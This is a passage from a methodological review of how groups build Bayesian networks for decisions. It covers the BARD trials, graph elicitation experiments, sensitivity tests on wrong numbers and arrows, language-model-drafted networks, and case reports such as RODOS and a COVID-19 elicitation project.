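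About half the participants left before the end. In the last week, 28 of the 58 individuals and 105 of the 198 team members completed the task. *BARD* (Nicholson, Korb and colleagues, 2020), the developers' description of the system, says that 145 team members took part in all five weeks, which is inconsistent with these figures. The organisers formed new teams from the remaining members before each problem, so 21 teams still handed in a final report. After the organisers excluded people who had missed either part of Cyberattack, only 23 individuals were left to compare with the teams.

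During training, 29% of the team members dropped out, against 12% of the individuals, which may have affected the two groups' results differently. If those who left found networks hard, the results describe people willing to learn the method. Korb and colleagues think dropout is more likely to have helped the individuals, because each weak individual who left raised that group's average, while a team could already ignore a weak member. They add that IARPA meant to offer the software only to analysts who wanted it. A council has less choice because it needs whoever knows the reservoir, including an engineer who dislikes the software.

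Two possible problems look less serious. BARD's reports followed a template, so markers could have guessed which reports came from teams. To test for bias, the organisers disguised 30 reports as coming from the other group and found no effect on the marks. Some of the best individuals also appeared to have used Bayesian tools against the rules, which would have reduced the teams' lead. But the template could have earned teams points by reminding them to state things that people often omit, which would be a benefit of BARD but not of the network.

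### How much could group size explain?

The design's main weakness is that it compares teams with individuals, so it cannot separate the effect of the software from that of group size, as Nicholson and colleagues acknowledge. They wanted to match IARPA's trial and lacked the resources for a third condition in which teams used office software.

An average of 5.2 members per team took part each week. For a rough estimate of the effect of group size, suppose that five people without a network each wrote a report and the group always submitted the best one. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the best of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Real groups would sometimes pick the wrong report, but they could also combine good points from several. Group size alone might therefore explain most of the BARD teams' advantage of 1.4 on Cyberattack and about half of their advantage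 of 2.2 on Kernel Error. Korb and colleagues think it highly unlikely that groups with office software would have outperformed the BARD teams. Even if they are right, the BARD teams' advantage over such groups could be much smaller than their advantage over individuals.

The teams also used more labour. Five people in a two-hour session spend ten working hours on a problem, which a council would have to weigh against the cost of a telephone call to the laboratory.

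The problems favoured networks because each had a definite answer and the instructions supplied the probabilities, including those that described how the pieces of evidence depended on one another. Korb and colleagues compare a network to a calculator, which combines whatever numbers people enter without checking whether they are true. Their trial tested whether people could use a network to combine the information they were given. The council's experts can already do that, but they disagree about what to enter. For them, the equivalent of Cyberattack would be a letter in which the laboratory explained how the technicians took the samples and how often the two results are wrong together. Such a letter would leave no real dispute about structure, and there was no such dispute in the trial.

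The marks were for written reports, so the trial also provides little evidence about the graphs. Korb and colleagues did not score the teams' networks for accuracy, because the individuals had produced no networks to compare them with.

### Networks without groups

A second experiment tested individuals instead of groups. In *Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving*, Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues (2020) gave 29 people a version of BARD without its social features and 30 people blank Word documents. Everyone worked alone under exam conditions on three problems, including Kernel Error and Cyberattack, with two and a half hours per problem. Two markers scored every report.

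The people who built networks earned 48% of the points and the others 32%, for a Glass' Δ of 0.85 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 1.17). On the questions that the problems explicitly asked, leaving out marks for explanation, the scores were 48% and 20%, and Δ was 1.62. Korb and colleagues give the second Δ as 1.4, but either value is larger than the Δ for the whole report. We would expect this if the software helps mainly with calculation, and it makes the report template a less likely explanation for the difference.

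Participants in both groups worked alone, so group size cannot explain the difference. Training might explain some of it, since the network builders had three and a half hours and the others had one and a half. The method of assigning people to groups was also weaker than in the team trial, because it depended on the dates they had signed up for. Any difference between people who chose different weeks could therefore have affected the scores.

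Korb and colleagues use this experiment to argue that working in a group adds to the benefit of using a network. The average effect was about 1.7 for teams and 0.8 for individuals. But the teams earned 41% of the points, while people working alone with the same kind of software earned 48%. The effect was larger for teams because their comparison group earned only 17% of the points, against 32% for the individuals' comparison group. Korb and colleagues suggest that the laboratory setting, the choice of participants and bonuses of up to £250 raised everyone's scores in the individual experiment. The two experiments also differed in one of their three problems, so comparing their effects gives only weak evidence about groups. A trial that compared teams and individuals using the same software would test the claim directly.

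### Seeing other people's graphs

The third BARD experiment, reported in *Improving the production and evaluation of structural models using a Delphi process* (Crawford, Bolger and colleagues, 2020), was about structure. People with a little training drew graphs for two problems. They chose variables from a list and did not have to supply probabilities. Each participant then saw six other graphs for the same problem, rated them on a seven-point scale and could revise their own.

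The experimenters scored each graph by its edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn it into a correct one. Revised graphs were better than first attempts, and the graphs with the highest ratings were better still. The effects ranged from 0.5 to 1.3. Rating also seemed quicker and easier than revising, so Crawford and colleagues recommend that groups do both. A facilitator with little time could ask busy experts to rate one another's drafts before anybody tries to merge them.

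The participants believed that the six graphs came from other members of their group, but similar people had drawn them earlier and the experimenters had curated them. People can only give their top rating to a good graph if the six include one. A real panel whose members all make the same mistake has no good graph to choose, and the experiment did not measure how often that happens. Some of the improvement in the revised graphs may also have come from taking a second look, which people can do without seeing anyone else's work.

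The process would at least make each of the council's experts look at the disputed arrow, but they would still have to ask the laboratory about the samples. In the experiment, everyone had the same written problem, and a graph was better if it fitted the text better.

Researchers can also collect many graphs from a crowd. Serwylo (2017) developed a new workflow for obtaining networks from experts, intended to make it easier to arrange interviews with many people, resolve their conflicting opinions and cope with the rapid growth in the number of probabilities. Nicholson and colleagues credit Serwylo with pioneering the collection of structures from an online crowd and their automatic merging. This was not a Delphi process. Automatic merging saves a lot of time, but counting arrows gives no opportunity to question contributors about what they know. If a hundred residents drew the council's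 graph, few would think of the sample bottles, and the merged result would probably be Graph A whatever the laboratory had done.

### Asking about each link or drawing the whole graph

A facilitator must also decide how to ask for the arrows. In *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public about everyday objects, comparing two methods. Some participants saw the parts of an object on a screen and drew arrows between them. The others answered a counterfactual question about every ordered pair of parts, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still give light if somebody removed the outlet. "No" meant that the outlet was a cause of the light. Since the outlet may act only through the cord, the experimenters then deleted direct links between parts that were already connected indirectly, except where two parts seemed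 to cause each other.

The first experiment used four kinds of lamp and had 195 participants after exclusions. The second had 233 participants and used ten objects, from a hand mixer with five parts to a bicycle with twelve. Each participant saw three of the objects. The experimenters agreed on a correct graph for each object and checked it against expert knowledge on the internet. The hit rate is the share of the correct graph's links that a participant included. The false-alarm rate is the share of links absent from the correct graph that the participant added.

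| | Questions | Drawing |
|---|---|---|
| **Four lamps** | | |
| Hit rate | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Links per graph | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 2.14 | 1.46 |
| **Ten objects** | | |
| Hit rate | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Links per graph | 21.8 | 8.4 |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The questions led people to include more links, both real and false. To find out whether the questions also helped people tell the two apart, Tatlidil and colleagues used d′, a measure from research on perception. It converts the rates of including real and false links to positions on a bell curve and subtracts the second position from the first, so somebody who adds links at random scores zero. Scores were higher with the questions than with drawing in both experiments, and Tatlidil and colleagues conclude that the questions produce more accurate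 graphs. The difference was significant for all four lamps but for only three of the ten other objects. Scores for the sink and the electric mixer were somewhat higher with drawing, though the difference could be due to chance.

Whether answering questions is "more accurate" than drawing the graph depends on how one counts mistakes. A sparse graph has many more absent links than real ones, so even a small rise in the false-alarm rate adds many wrong arrows. The council's six nodes allow 30 arrows, counting both directions, and Graph A has five of them, which leaves 25 that should be absent. At the rates from the second experiment, people who drew the graph would miss 3.6 arrows and add 2.3 wrong ones, for about six mistakes. People who answered questions would miss only 2.3 but add 5.8, for about eight. Drawing would therefore score better on edit distance, the measure used in the experiment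 with other people's graphs, although answering questions scores better on d′.

A missing arrow is usually a worse mistake than an extra one, so a group still has some reason to prefer pairwise questions and then look for arrows to remove. The group would need patience, because this method asks about every pair of variables twice, once in each direction, and produces the crowded graphs that people complain about.

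Tatlidil and colleagues suspect that the questions work because they make people consider every pair, including pairs whose links they would otherwise overlook, but their experiments were not designed to test this. The standard of correctness may also have favored the questions. In the correct graph for a kerosene lamp, fuel is one cause of the chimney preventing smoke, because without fuel there is no smoke to prevent. Someone asked what would happen without fuel may well give that answer, but someone drawing freely could reasonably think the chimney works the same way with or without fuel.

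The questions would not work for the council's dispute. If asked "If nobody had run Test 1, would Test 2 still give its result?", both experts would say yes, because the first test does not cause the second. Their answers would produce no arrow between the tests, and the experts would appear to agree on Graph A. The shared bottle would appear in the graph only if somebody had listed it as a variable. To discover this kind of dependence, a facilitator also has to ask whether the result of one test would help predict the result of the other.

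### Would two experts draw the same graph?

To learn from an expert's graph, a group needs to know how much graphs vary between equally qualified people. If independent experts usually agree on nine arrows out of ten, a disputed arrow is unusual and worth investigating. But when they agree on only half, the discussion in a meeting may influence the graph everyone accepts more than the experts' knowledge does.

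The experiments above do not measure this. They compare graphs with a correct answer or mark written reports, and their participants were mostly students and members of the public. The hit rates do hint at how much two people's graphs would overlap. People who drew the lamps included 54% of the real links. If every link had been equally easy to notice, two people would both have included a given link only 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). Some links are more obvious than others, so the true overlap was probably higher, but it may still have been low, even though most people have lamps at home.

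The maps of seabed mining and forest fires cannot fill this gap, because the people who made them also chose their own variables. In a direct test, several qualified people would work separately from the same case file and the same precisely defined variables, and researchers would compare the arrows they drew. Each person should also repeat the exercise after a few weeks. Tatlidil and colleagues suggest that people construct a causal model in response to the question rather than carrying a fixed one in their heads. If so, two graphs drawn by the same expert at different times might differ nearly as much as graphs drawn by different experts.

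### From better reasoning to better decisions

None of these experiments scored participants on a decision. In the trials of BARD, participants estimated probabilities and explained their estimates. Nicholson and colleagues describe a version of the software with no nodes for decisions or utilities, so a team could not have used that version to rank options by expected utility.

One of BARD's training problems shows why the difference matters. A swimmer tests positive for drugs twice, then proves that she was taking an approved medicine that can cause a positive result. In the model solution, the probability that she cheated rises from 1% to 32% after the first test and 96% after the second, then falls to 49% after she proves she was taking the medicine. The rules require a probability of at least 98% for a ban. Somebody who overlooked the medicine would overstate the probability by 47 percentage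 points but still correctly decide against a ban. Somebody who said 98.5% instead of 96% after the second test would be off by only 2.5 points but would wrongly ban her.

A trial of decisions would therefore need to assign a utility to each outcome and score the options that groups choose. Groups with networks would have to be the same size as groups without them, and some groups would need members who really disagreed about an arrow.

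## Computer tests of wrong arrows, wrong numbers and machine-made graphs

Trials with people are slow, and in most real problems nobody knows the correct graph to compare people's graphs with. In computer tests, researchers instead treat one network as correct, change some of its numbers or arrows, and measure how much its answers change. This shows how much a mistake would matter if the original network were right.

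Many tests use the same published networks. According to Peixoto's online catalogue, experts built most of them. Alarm, with 37 nodes and 46 arrows, is for monitoring intensive care patients. Hailfinder, with 56 nodes and 66 arrows, is for forecasting severe weather in northeastern Colorado.

### Noise in the probabilities

Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues (2013) tested wrong numbers on a large scale in *Why is diagnosis using belief networks insensitive to imprecision in probabilities?*, a paper from 1996. They took three networks, with 42, 146 and 245 nodes, from a bigger one for diseases of the liver and bile ducts, and used the full network to generate imaginary patients. They added random errors to one kind of number at a time: how common each disease is, how often it produces a given finding, or how often the finding appears without it. In all, they tested 273 networks in 291,200 runs.

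The errors act on the odds, so no probability can leave the range from 0 to 1:

log₁₀(new odds) = log₁₀(old odds) + e

The error e comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. At σ = 1, the lowest level tested, a typical error multiplies or divides the odds by ten. The council's 0.9 probability that contaminated water tests positive would become 0.99 or 0.47.

Henrion and colleagues scored each network by the average probability it assigned to the truth. Without noise, the score was 0.73 for diseases that patients had and 0.97 for the absence of diseases they didn't have. Noise lowered the score, most when it was in the probabilities that diseases produce findings, but the researchers thought the drop surprisingly small for such large errors.

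They give two reasons. Many of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 after the findings were entered, and dividing odds of 999 to 1 by ten still leaves a probability of 0.99. The score also lets errors in opposite directions cancel. In their example, a disease has a probability of 0.7, and one program always gives 0.7 while another gives 1.0 in half the cases and 0.4 in the other half. Both score 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average (the paper misprints this as 0.56).

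A council would do worse with the noisy program. If the probability of contamination were 0.7, it should issue a notice and lose 50. With the noisy program it would hold off half the time, with an expected loss of 70, so its average loss would be 60. Henrion and colleagues argue that decisions are generally less sensitive to errors than diagnoses are, so a robust diagnosis means a robust decision. This is reasonable for a single case, because many errors do not move the probability across a decision threshold, but it does not follow when the diagnosis is robust only on average because errors cancel.

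Onisko and Druzdzel (2024), in *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Noise in Their Parameters*, repeated the test on Hepar II, a network for liver disorders with 70 nodes and 2,139 numbers. Three doctors had spent about 50 hours in interviews on its structure. The average probability of the true disease rose with noise, probably because random errors made rare diseases look more common. But for individual patients, the order of the most probable diseases changed. They then counted how often the most probable disease was the true one, in Hepar II and seven smaller medical networks. Noise reduced this accuracy, but had little effect when σ was below about 0.2. With σ at 0.2, a typical error would change the council's 0.9 to 0.85 or 0.93.

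Overconfident numbers, which are too close to 0 or 1, did less harm than random errors, and underconfident numbers did the most. This is reassuring for anyone who relies on experts, who tend to be overconfident, but only when the decision depends on which state is most probable. Suppose overconfident tables lowered the probability of contamination from 0.33 to 0.2. Clean water would still be the more probable state, so the number of correct diagnoses would not change. But a council that put unprotected contamination at 200 has a threshold of 0.25 for issuing a notice, so it would wrongly decide against one.

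The size of the noise is another weakness of the 1996 test. Kipersztok and Wang (2001), in *Another look at sensitivity of Bayesian networks to imprecise probabilities*, argue that differences in sensitivity found this way may be valid only while the noisy values cluster around a single peak. At σ = 1 and above, the values cluster near 0 and 1 instead, so none of the test's three noise levels meets this condition.

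### Missing and reversed arrows

Onisko and Druzdzel have reached opposite conclusions at different times about how much arrows matter. In *Impact of Bayesian Network Model Structure* (2014), they removed or reversed the arrows of six medical networks, a tenth at a time, and re-estimated the tables from patient records after each change. Removing half the arrows lowered the share of correct diagnoses by only a few percent, and reversing arrows made almost no difference. They concluded that structure mattered less than people believed.

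But the share of correct diagnoses can hide a great deal of damage. In one of Onisko and Druzdzel's data sets, from fetal heart monitoring, 78% of the cases are normal, so a network with no arrows always picks "normal" and is right 78% of the time, although it is useless. In *Sensitivity of Bayesian Networks to Errors in Their Structure* (2024), they switched to a measure called AUC, the chance that a network gives a higher probability of a condition to a random patient who has it than to a random patient who doesn't. A perfect network scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5.

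They tested eight networks this way, and the damage now visibly reduced performance. Removing the most informative fifth of the nodes from the heart-monitoring network lowered its AUC from 0.94 to 0.83, and removing two fifths lowered it to 0.64. Most of the networks could still lose about 10% of their nodes or 20% of their arrows, or have 70% of their arrows reversed, with minimal loss of performance. Reversals probably do so little harm because many produce an equivalent or similar graph, and re-estimating the tables compensates for most of the change.

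Neither study added arrows. The 2014 paper argues that extra arrows would matter little, because the added parent would make no difference to the probabilities in the re-estimated tables, but this requires enough records. When Onisko and Druzdzel reversed every arrow in a breast cancer network, one node gained so many parents that its table had 299,376 rows, and they had only 286 patients to estimate it from.

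Reducing the number of states did little harm either. In *The sensitivity of belief networks to imprecise probabilities*, Pradhan, Henrion and colleagues (1996) replaced four levels of each disease and finding (absent, mild, moderate and severe) with two and found no significant effect on diagnosis. *Experimental analysis of large belief networks* reports a similar result. Choosing between two and three levels of contamination also hardly changed the council's probabilities.

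### Does structure matter more than numbers?

Onisko and Druzdzel advise modellers to concentrate on the structure and worry less about the overall precision of the numbers. Henrion and colleagues had said much the same, although the tests in their paper changed only numbers. The evidence supports this advice only in part. There is no common scale for comparing the loss of a fifth of the arrows with added noise at σ = 0.2, and the two 2024 studies used different measures. Also, a program re-estimated the tables from records after each change to the arrows, while the noisy numbers were left uncorrected.

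The measure matters at least as much as the type of damage. Suppose the technicians tested one sample twice, so that Graph B is right, but the council uses Graph A. Its network lacks one arrow out of six, which is within the tolerance that Onisko and Druzdzel found. Re-estimating the tables would not help, because each test has the same accuracy in both graphs. These are the results on four measures:

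| Measure | Council uses Graph B | Council uses Graph A |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the true state | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Most probable state is the true one | 90% | 81% |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average utility | −10 | −14.5 |

The AUC does not change, because in both graphs contamination is more probable after two positive results than after two negative ones. But the average loss rises by almost half, because the council issues a notice after every pair of positive results.

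A single wrong number can do exactly as much harm as a wrong arrow. If the council used Graph B but entered a false-positive rate of 0.09 instead of 0.2, it would issue the same unnecessary notices. Which mistake matters more therefore depends on the decision, so a general rule can't replace checking each case.

### Finding the numbers that could reverse a ranking

To check one number, an analyst treats it as an unknown x and keeps the rest of the network fixed. The probability of any set of observations is then a straight-line function of x, and a conditional probability is one such function divided by another:

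P(C | e) = (ax + b) / (cx + d)

A few runs of the network are enough to find the constants. Let x be the false-positive rate of Test 2 in Graph A. After two positive results,

P(C | e) = 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.18x)

This falls to 0.5 at x = 0.45. The council's figure is 0.2, so a moderate error would not change the decision to issue a notice. But the same laboratory runs both tests, and an error in one rate probably affects the other. If both rates are x, the second term becomes 0.9x², and the decision changes at x = 0.3. In Graph B, the decision changes if the rate is below 0.1.

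Checking numbers one at a time can thus make a decision look safer than it is. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Bayesian Networks*, Chan and Darwiche (2012) vary several table entries together and look for the smallest overall change that would produce a given answer.

Chan and Darwiche (2011), in *When do Numbers Really Matter?*, a paper from 2002, prove limits on how far changing a table entry can move an answer. For a yes-or-no node, multiplying the odds of one entry by some factor changes the odds of the answer by at most that factor. Two positive tests in Graph A give contamination odds of 2.25. Bringing them down to even would require multiplying the odds of a false positive on Test 2 by at least 2.25, from 0.25 to 0.56, a rate of 0.36. The council can ignore any smaller error in that one entry without running the network again. The limit also helps explain why answers near 0 or 1 withstand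 so much noise.

*Sensitivity analysis in decision circuits* (2012) shows how to find the range over which a number in an influence diagram can vary without changing the best option. *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams* (2012) points out that when there are several decisions, changing the policy for one leaves later policies optimal but may make earlier ones suboptimal, so the analyst must recheck the earlier ones. For example, the council's first test is worth nothing without the second, so if a rule prevented the council from ordering the second, it should not order the first.

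Renooij (2001), in *Probability Elicitation for Belief Networks*, describes a procedure in which experts start with rough numbers, the analyst finds the most influential ones, and the group spends its remaining time on those. Knowing that they can revise their numbers later may also reassure experts who dislike giving exact figures.

### Graphs from a language model

A rough graph from a machine might be a useful first draft if small errors in structure are often harmless. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked language models, the programs behind chatbots, to draw one. A single query gives the model each variable's name, description and possible values. The model must return the graph both as a list of each node's parents and as a list of arrows. A program checks that the two lists match and that the arrows form no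 loop, and queries the model again if either check fails.

When records are available, another program tries every addition, removal or reversal of one arrow. It scores each resulting graph by how well the graph fits the records, minus a penalty for every number the graph needs. The language model then picks one of the ten best changes or stops, for up to 20 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues measured the edit distance to the published graph, treating equivalent graphs as the same. For comparison, an empty graph's distance is the number of arrows in the published graph. These are some of their results, mostly averages over five runs. The "search" column gives the results for a standard program that uses the records without a language model.

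| Network | Empty graph | Model, no records | Search, 100 records | Model, 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 8 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Insurance | 52 | 35.6 | 54.0 | 40.2 |
| Alarm | 46 | 41.8 | 50.0 | 35.4 |
| Hailfinder | 66 | 76.8 | 72.0 | 75.0 |
| Blockchain | 13 | 15.2 | 13.2 | 11.0 |
| Covid | 34 | 45.0 | 32.6 | 32.8 |
| Disputed3 | 34 | 15.6 | 30.8 | 12.2 |

With 100 records, the language model did better than the standard search on five of the seven networks. On three of the seven, the graph it produced without records was further from the published one than an empty graph would be. This is partly a fault of edit distance, as in the tests of merged graphs, since an empty graph would be useless for a decision. But a distance of 77 on a network with 66 arrows still leaves a lot of work for whoever corrects the draft.

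Correcting a draft graph with too little data can make it worse. For Asia, a small fictitious network about lung disease, the model's first graph was perfect, but correcting it with 100 records introduced errors. With so few records, the penalty for extra parameters can outweigh a real but weak dependence. With 250 records, the distance from the true graph fell to 1.

The results also varied among the nine models that Zhang and colleagues compared on the task without records. On Alarm, the average distance ranged from 14.2 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 48.8 for DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o did better than its o3-pro. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones have appeared since, so these scores are a poor guide to what a current model could do.

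### Recall or reasoning?

Asia and Alarm date from the late 1980s, and researchers have reprinted them ever since. Their graphs are very probably in language models' training text, so a good score may only show that the model can recall them. Babakov and colleagues warned of this in 2024 after testing language models on well-known networks.

Zhang and colleagues tried to rule out recall by giving the model only the variables' names. The distance on Hailfinder rose from 76.8 to 118.7, and they conclude that the model reasons from the full descriptions instead of retrieving a stored graph. The result for Asia does not support this, since its graph was still perfect. The model could have recalled that graph or used general knowledge about smoking and lungs, and the test does not distinguish between the two. On Alarm, the distance rose only from 41.8 to 43.8.

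They also shuffled the order of the variables, which should make no difference to a model that reasons only from the descriptions. They call the results stable and cite two networks where the change was small, but on Hailfinder the distance rose to 97.8. One possible reason is that the model had relied on recall. Another is that the original list keeps related variables together, which would help any reader.

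Blockchain, Covid and Disputed3 provide a fairer test because they come from a collection published in 2025. Without records, the model did well on Disputed3 but worse than an empty graph on the other two. Testing newer models fairly will require newer networks, since the 2025 collection is now public too. The cleanest test would use an unpublished graph drawn by experts.

If a group only wants a draft, it is fine for the model to reproduce a published graph that fits the problem. But the model will lack local facts, such as how the town's technicians took this week's samples, because no training text records them. At best, it could suggest that the council ask.

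### A hundred answers from one model

In *Human-AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support*, Rahul and Chowdhury (2026) built a network of what leads people in India to consult a doctor of Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine, about diabetes. They drew the arrows themselves, from theories in health psychology, and used a language model for the numbers. The network has eight nodes and 99 independent numbers.

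Gemini 2.5 Flash first generated 100 fictional people, among them a 48-year-old housewife from Uttar Pradesh and a 32-year-old software engineer from Bengaluru. It then estimated the probabilities in every row of every table from each person's point of view. This took 8,601 queries, two hours and about six dollars. For each probability, Rahul and Chowdhury dropped the highest tenth and the lowest tenth of the estimates and averaged the rest.

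In the finished network, 53% of people have a high intention to consult such a doctor. Among those who feel confident that they could follow the treatment, 84% do. But making everyone confident would add only about one percentage point, because confident people also tend to have a favourable attitude. The largest gain, about 15 points, comes from raising confidence and social influence together, which the paper recommends.

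The recommendation depends on the model's answers, and nobody has compared those with the answers of real customers. Rahul and Chowdhury call this their most fundamental limitation. They re-estimated the tables from 100,000 imaginary customers drawn from those same tables, which adds no information about real customers. They also checked 11 predictions from the psychological theories, and seven came out as expected. The theories are probably in the model's training text, so this agreement is weak evidence about customers.

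One of the seven, that people under stronger social influence have a lower intention, is even hard to reconcile with the recommendation. This is true in the network, but when the calculation treats social influence as something a provider can change, raising it increases intention by 7.5 points. The node's states describe how strongly other people influence a customer but not in which direction, so a provider could not tell from the network what kind of campaign to run.

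Do 100 invented people count as 100 experts? As with experts who share the same training, averaging cannot remove the errors that all the answers have in common. If the errors of any two answers have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 answers are worth about nine. With 0.5 they are worth about two, and asking another thousand invented people would barely help. Nobody knows the correlation here, but it is unlikely to be small when every answer comes from the same model.

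Rahul and Chowdhury suggest asking models from several companies, which should lower the correlation, although models trained on much the same text may still share mistakes. They also suggest surveying real people. A sensitivity analysis could first pick out the few of the 99 numbers that might change the recommendation, so the survey would only have to cover those.

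## Case reports and records of use

Experiments and computer tests need a known answer to score against. Groups that build networks for real decisions have no such answer, so most of the evidence about these groups comes from their own case reports. The reports describe how the work went, what people argued about, and sometimes whether anyone used the result.

### RODOS and the lost uncertainty

After the 1986 Chernobyl explosion, European governments responded in different and often conflicting ways, which confused the public. Several European institutes therefore developed a common system, RODOS (Real-time On-line Decision Support), to compare measures for protecting people and food after a nuclear accident. Smith and colleagues, one of whom worked on RODOS, describe its development. The system is a set of separate modules rather than a single Bayesian network. Each module forecasts one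 part of an emergency, such as the spread of the plume or its effects on people, animals and plants.

In the early 1990s, the International Chernobyl Project studied how officials had chosen protective measures after the accident. Its organisers held five decision conferences, meetings in which the parties to a decision build a simple model of it together. The participants turned out to care about more than the factors in a standard cost-benefit analysis, so the developers decided that RODOS had to score options on several criteria. A sample output compares four strategies for about 706,000 people:

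| People relocated | People protected by other means | Fatal cancers averted | Hereditary effects averted | Cost (billion roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 703,000 | 380 | 60 | 14 |
| 20,000 | 686,000 | 650 | 100 | 15 |
| 160,000 | 546,000 | 1,700 | 260 | 17 |
| 706,000 | 0 | 3,200 | 500 | 28 |

Suppose that a group cares only about health and money. Relocating 20,000 people instead of 3,000 averts 270 more cancers and costs an extra billion roubles, or about 3.7 million per cancer averted. Relocating 160,000 instead of 20,000 averts another 1,050 and costs two billion more, or about 1.9 million each. If the group thinks the first increase is worth the money, it should think the same of the second, so relocating 20,000 is never the best option. It could be the best option for a group that also counts the harm of relocating another 140,000 people.

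Every figure in the table is a single estimate, with no indication of its uncertainty. The developers knew that uncertainty mattered, but the modules handled it in different ways and many left it out. Scientists later built probabilistic modules for only some parts of the system, such as the size of the release and the spread of the plume. These needed a lot more computation, and it was unclear which formula could combine the judgments of groups that had worked separately with different information. In the end, each module passed the next a single list of averages.

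Averages alone can lead to the wrong decision, as with the laboratory's doubtful batch of chemicals. If a plume will either miss a town or give it a dangerous dose, the average dose can still be harmless. Smith and colleagues developed their conditions for combining panels partly to address this problem. They describe the design of RODOS, so we cannot tell from their account whether officials would follow its rankings in an emergency.

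### A ranking of British food policies

The work on British food poverty, used in several earlier examples, got as far as producing a ranking. Smith and colleagues were developing the system with Warwickshire County Council. According to *A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK*, council officers chose health, education and social unrest as the outcomes that mattered, and the modellers added cost. The modellers traced the causes of these outcomes through the research literature, checked them with specialists and built a network of 16 nodes, which they then divided among nine panels. For example, a weather panel would report to a panel on food supply, which would report to a panel on food prices.

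The modellers' rule was again to include disputed arrows at first and check them later with a sensitivity analysis. They never convened the panels, so unsurprisingly they mention no particular arrow in dispute. Instead, they named suitable bodies, such as the Met Office (the national weather service), and wrote plausible models on the panels' behalf from public statistics for 2008 to 2018. The case therefore tests the calculation, but not whether real panels could agree on what the theory requires them to share.

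The modellers compared five scenarios:

| Scenario | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Food prices fall by 25% | 0.2091 |
| A farm policy reduces food production by 25% | 0.2161 |
| Food prices fall by 15% and household incomes rise by 15% | 0.2232 |
| No change | 0.2400 |
| Food prices rise by 25% | 0.2808 |

The score combines hospital diagnoses of malnutrition with the share of pupils aged about 16 whom the education ministry classes as disadvantaged. The modellers assumed equal weights for the two. They left out social unrest for lack of data. They also left cost for the decision-makers to discuss afterwards, so a council cannot tell from the ranking whether cheaper food is worth the subsidy.

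The second place in the ranking is odd, since producing less food should not leave people better fed. The modellers describe the change as "related to prices", so the variable may measure the price of food products rather than the quantity. The same research group advises others to define every variable precisely before drawing any arrows, but a reader cannot be sure what this variable measures.

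The measure of education has a more serious problem. Pupils count as disadvantaged if they have been eligible for free school meals, so a policy that extended free meals to more pupils would raise the measure and worsen the score. The same policy ranked first in Leonelli and Smith's illustration, which used other measures. The ministry also widened its definition in 2015 to include children adopted from care, which raised the figures without any change in the children's lives.

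The modellers also had only 11 annual values from which to estimate the equation for household income, which has five coefficients that can all drift from year to year. They call the system a proof of concept and report no decision based on the scores.

A project in rural South Africa had far more data, and its experts were local residents. Those on a community advisory group were frustrated that they did not know which intervention would help people get enough food. Eyre, House and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian belief network modelling of household food security in rural South Africa*, therefore asked members of the group to supply the arrows. The researchers chose the variables from the literature and put them in causal order. A local member of staff then went through the list with the residents and asked them the usual questions about relevance. An algorithm produced a second graph from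 records of 11,739 households, and a third using the residents' graph as its starting point.

The third graph gave the best predictions, and the researchers also found its causal links the most credible. But they had fixed the order of the variables for both the residents and the algorithm, so the two could disagree about whether a link existed but not about its direction. Their agreement on direction is therefore no evidence that the arrows are right. Eyre and colleagues simulated some interventions and presented the network as a tool for experts choosing between them.

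### COVID-19: settling a graph by video call

In early 2020, a team based in Australia began to map how COVID-19 damages the body. Few patient records were public, and new papers often contradicted one another. Mascaro, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Modeling COVID-19 disease processes by remote elicitation of causal Bayesian networks*, describe how 35 clinicians and other specialists spent 126 hours in online meetings on the networks' structure. Australia had few cases at the time, so many doctors were free to take part but had little experience of treating the disease, and their main job was to interpret the literature.

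The team held seven two-hour workshops. Before each one, its members reviewed the literature and drew a starting graph for the experts to criticise. A modeller then took one variable at a time and asked for its direct causes and effects. When somebody added a variable between two others, the modeller asked whether the arrow directly linking those two was still necessary. Afterwards, the team gave the graph rough probabilities and checked whether it could reproduce typical cases. In 15 follow-up meetings, specialists clarified details or reviewed the result. Most reviewers had not helped to build the graph they were reviewing.

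Surveys worked less well than conversation. The team sent out one with 100 questions, but the experts often felt that the answer depended on details the question left out. Those details were easier to supply in conversation. The team also had "coordinators" who knew some medicine and some modelling, and could translate between the medical experts and the modellers.

The experts agreed about most of what was established at the time, but not about the immune response. The team put considerable effort into a separate model of it, then set that model aside because the details seemed unnecessary for predicting patients' outcomes. They also dropped most of a model for diagnosis once accurate tests became available. In both cases, considering the network's purpose helped them avoid an argument or some work.

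The team handled two other uncertain mechanisms in opposite ways. Nobody knew whether the virus usually spread down from the nose and throat, travelled through the blood or infected the lower airways directly, so the team included all three routes. Some patients had dangerously low oxygen but did not feel short of breath, and one hypothesis was that the virus affected the nerves that signal a need for air. The team left out the arrow for this effect because the idea was still very speculative. Both choices are defensible, but leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than including one.

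The later reviewers were new to the graph, so their agreement is stronger evidence than further agreement from its builders would be. However, they saw the finished graph before giving their views, and the workshops had started from the team's draft, so both groups may have been influenced by what they were shown. The team chose flexible discussion over a Delphi process because discussion was quicker and easier for busy clinicians.

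The team published two graphs, one for the initial infection and one for complications. Neither contains options or utilities, and their probabilities are only indicative. The team was using the graphs to develop tools for prognosis and other clinical tasks. The graphs may well help researchers plan studies, but a hospital could not use them on their own to rank treatments.

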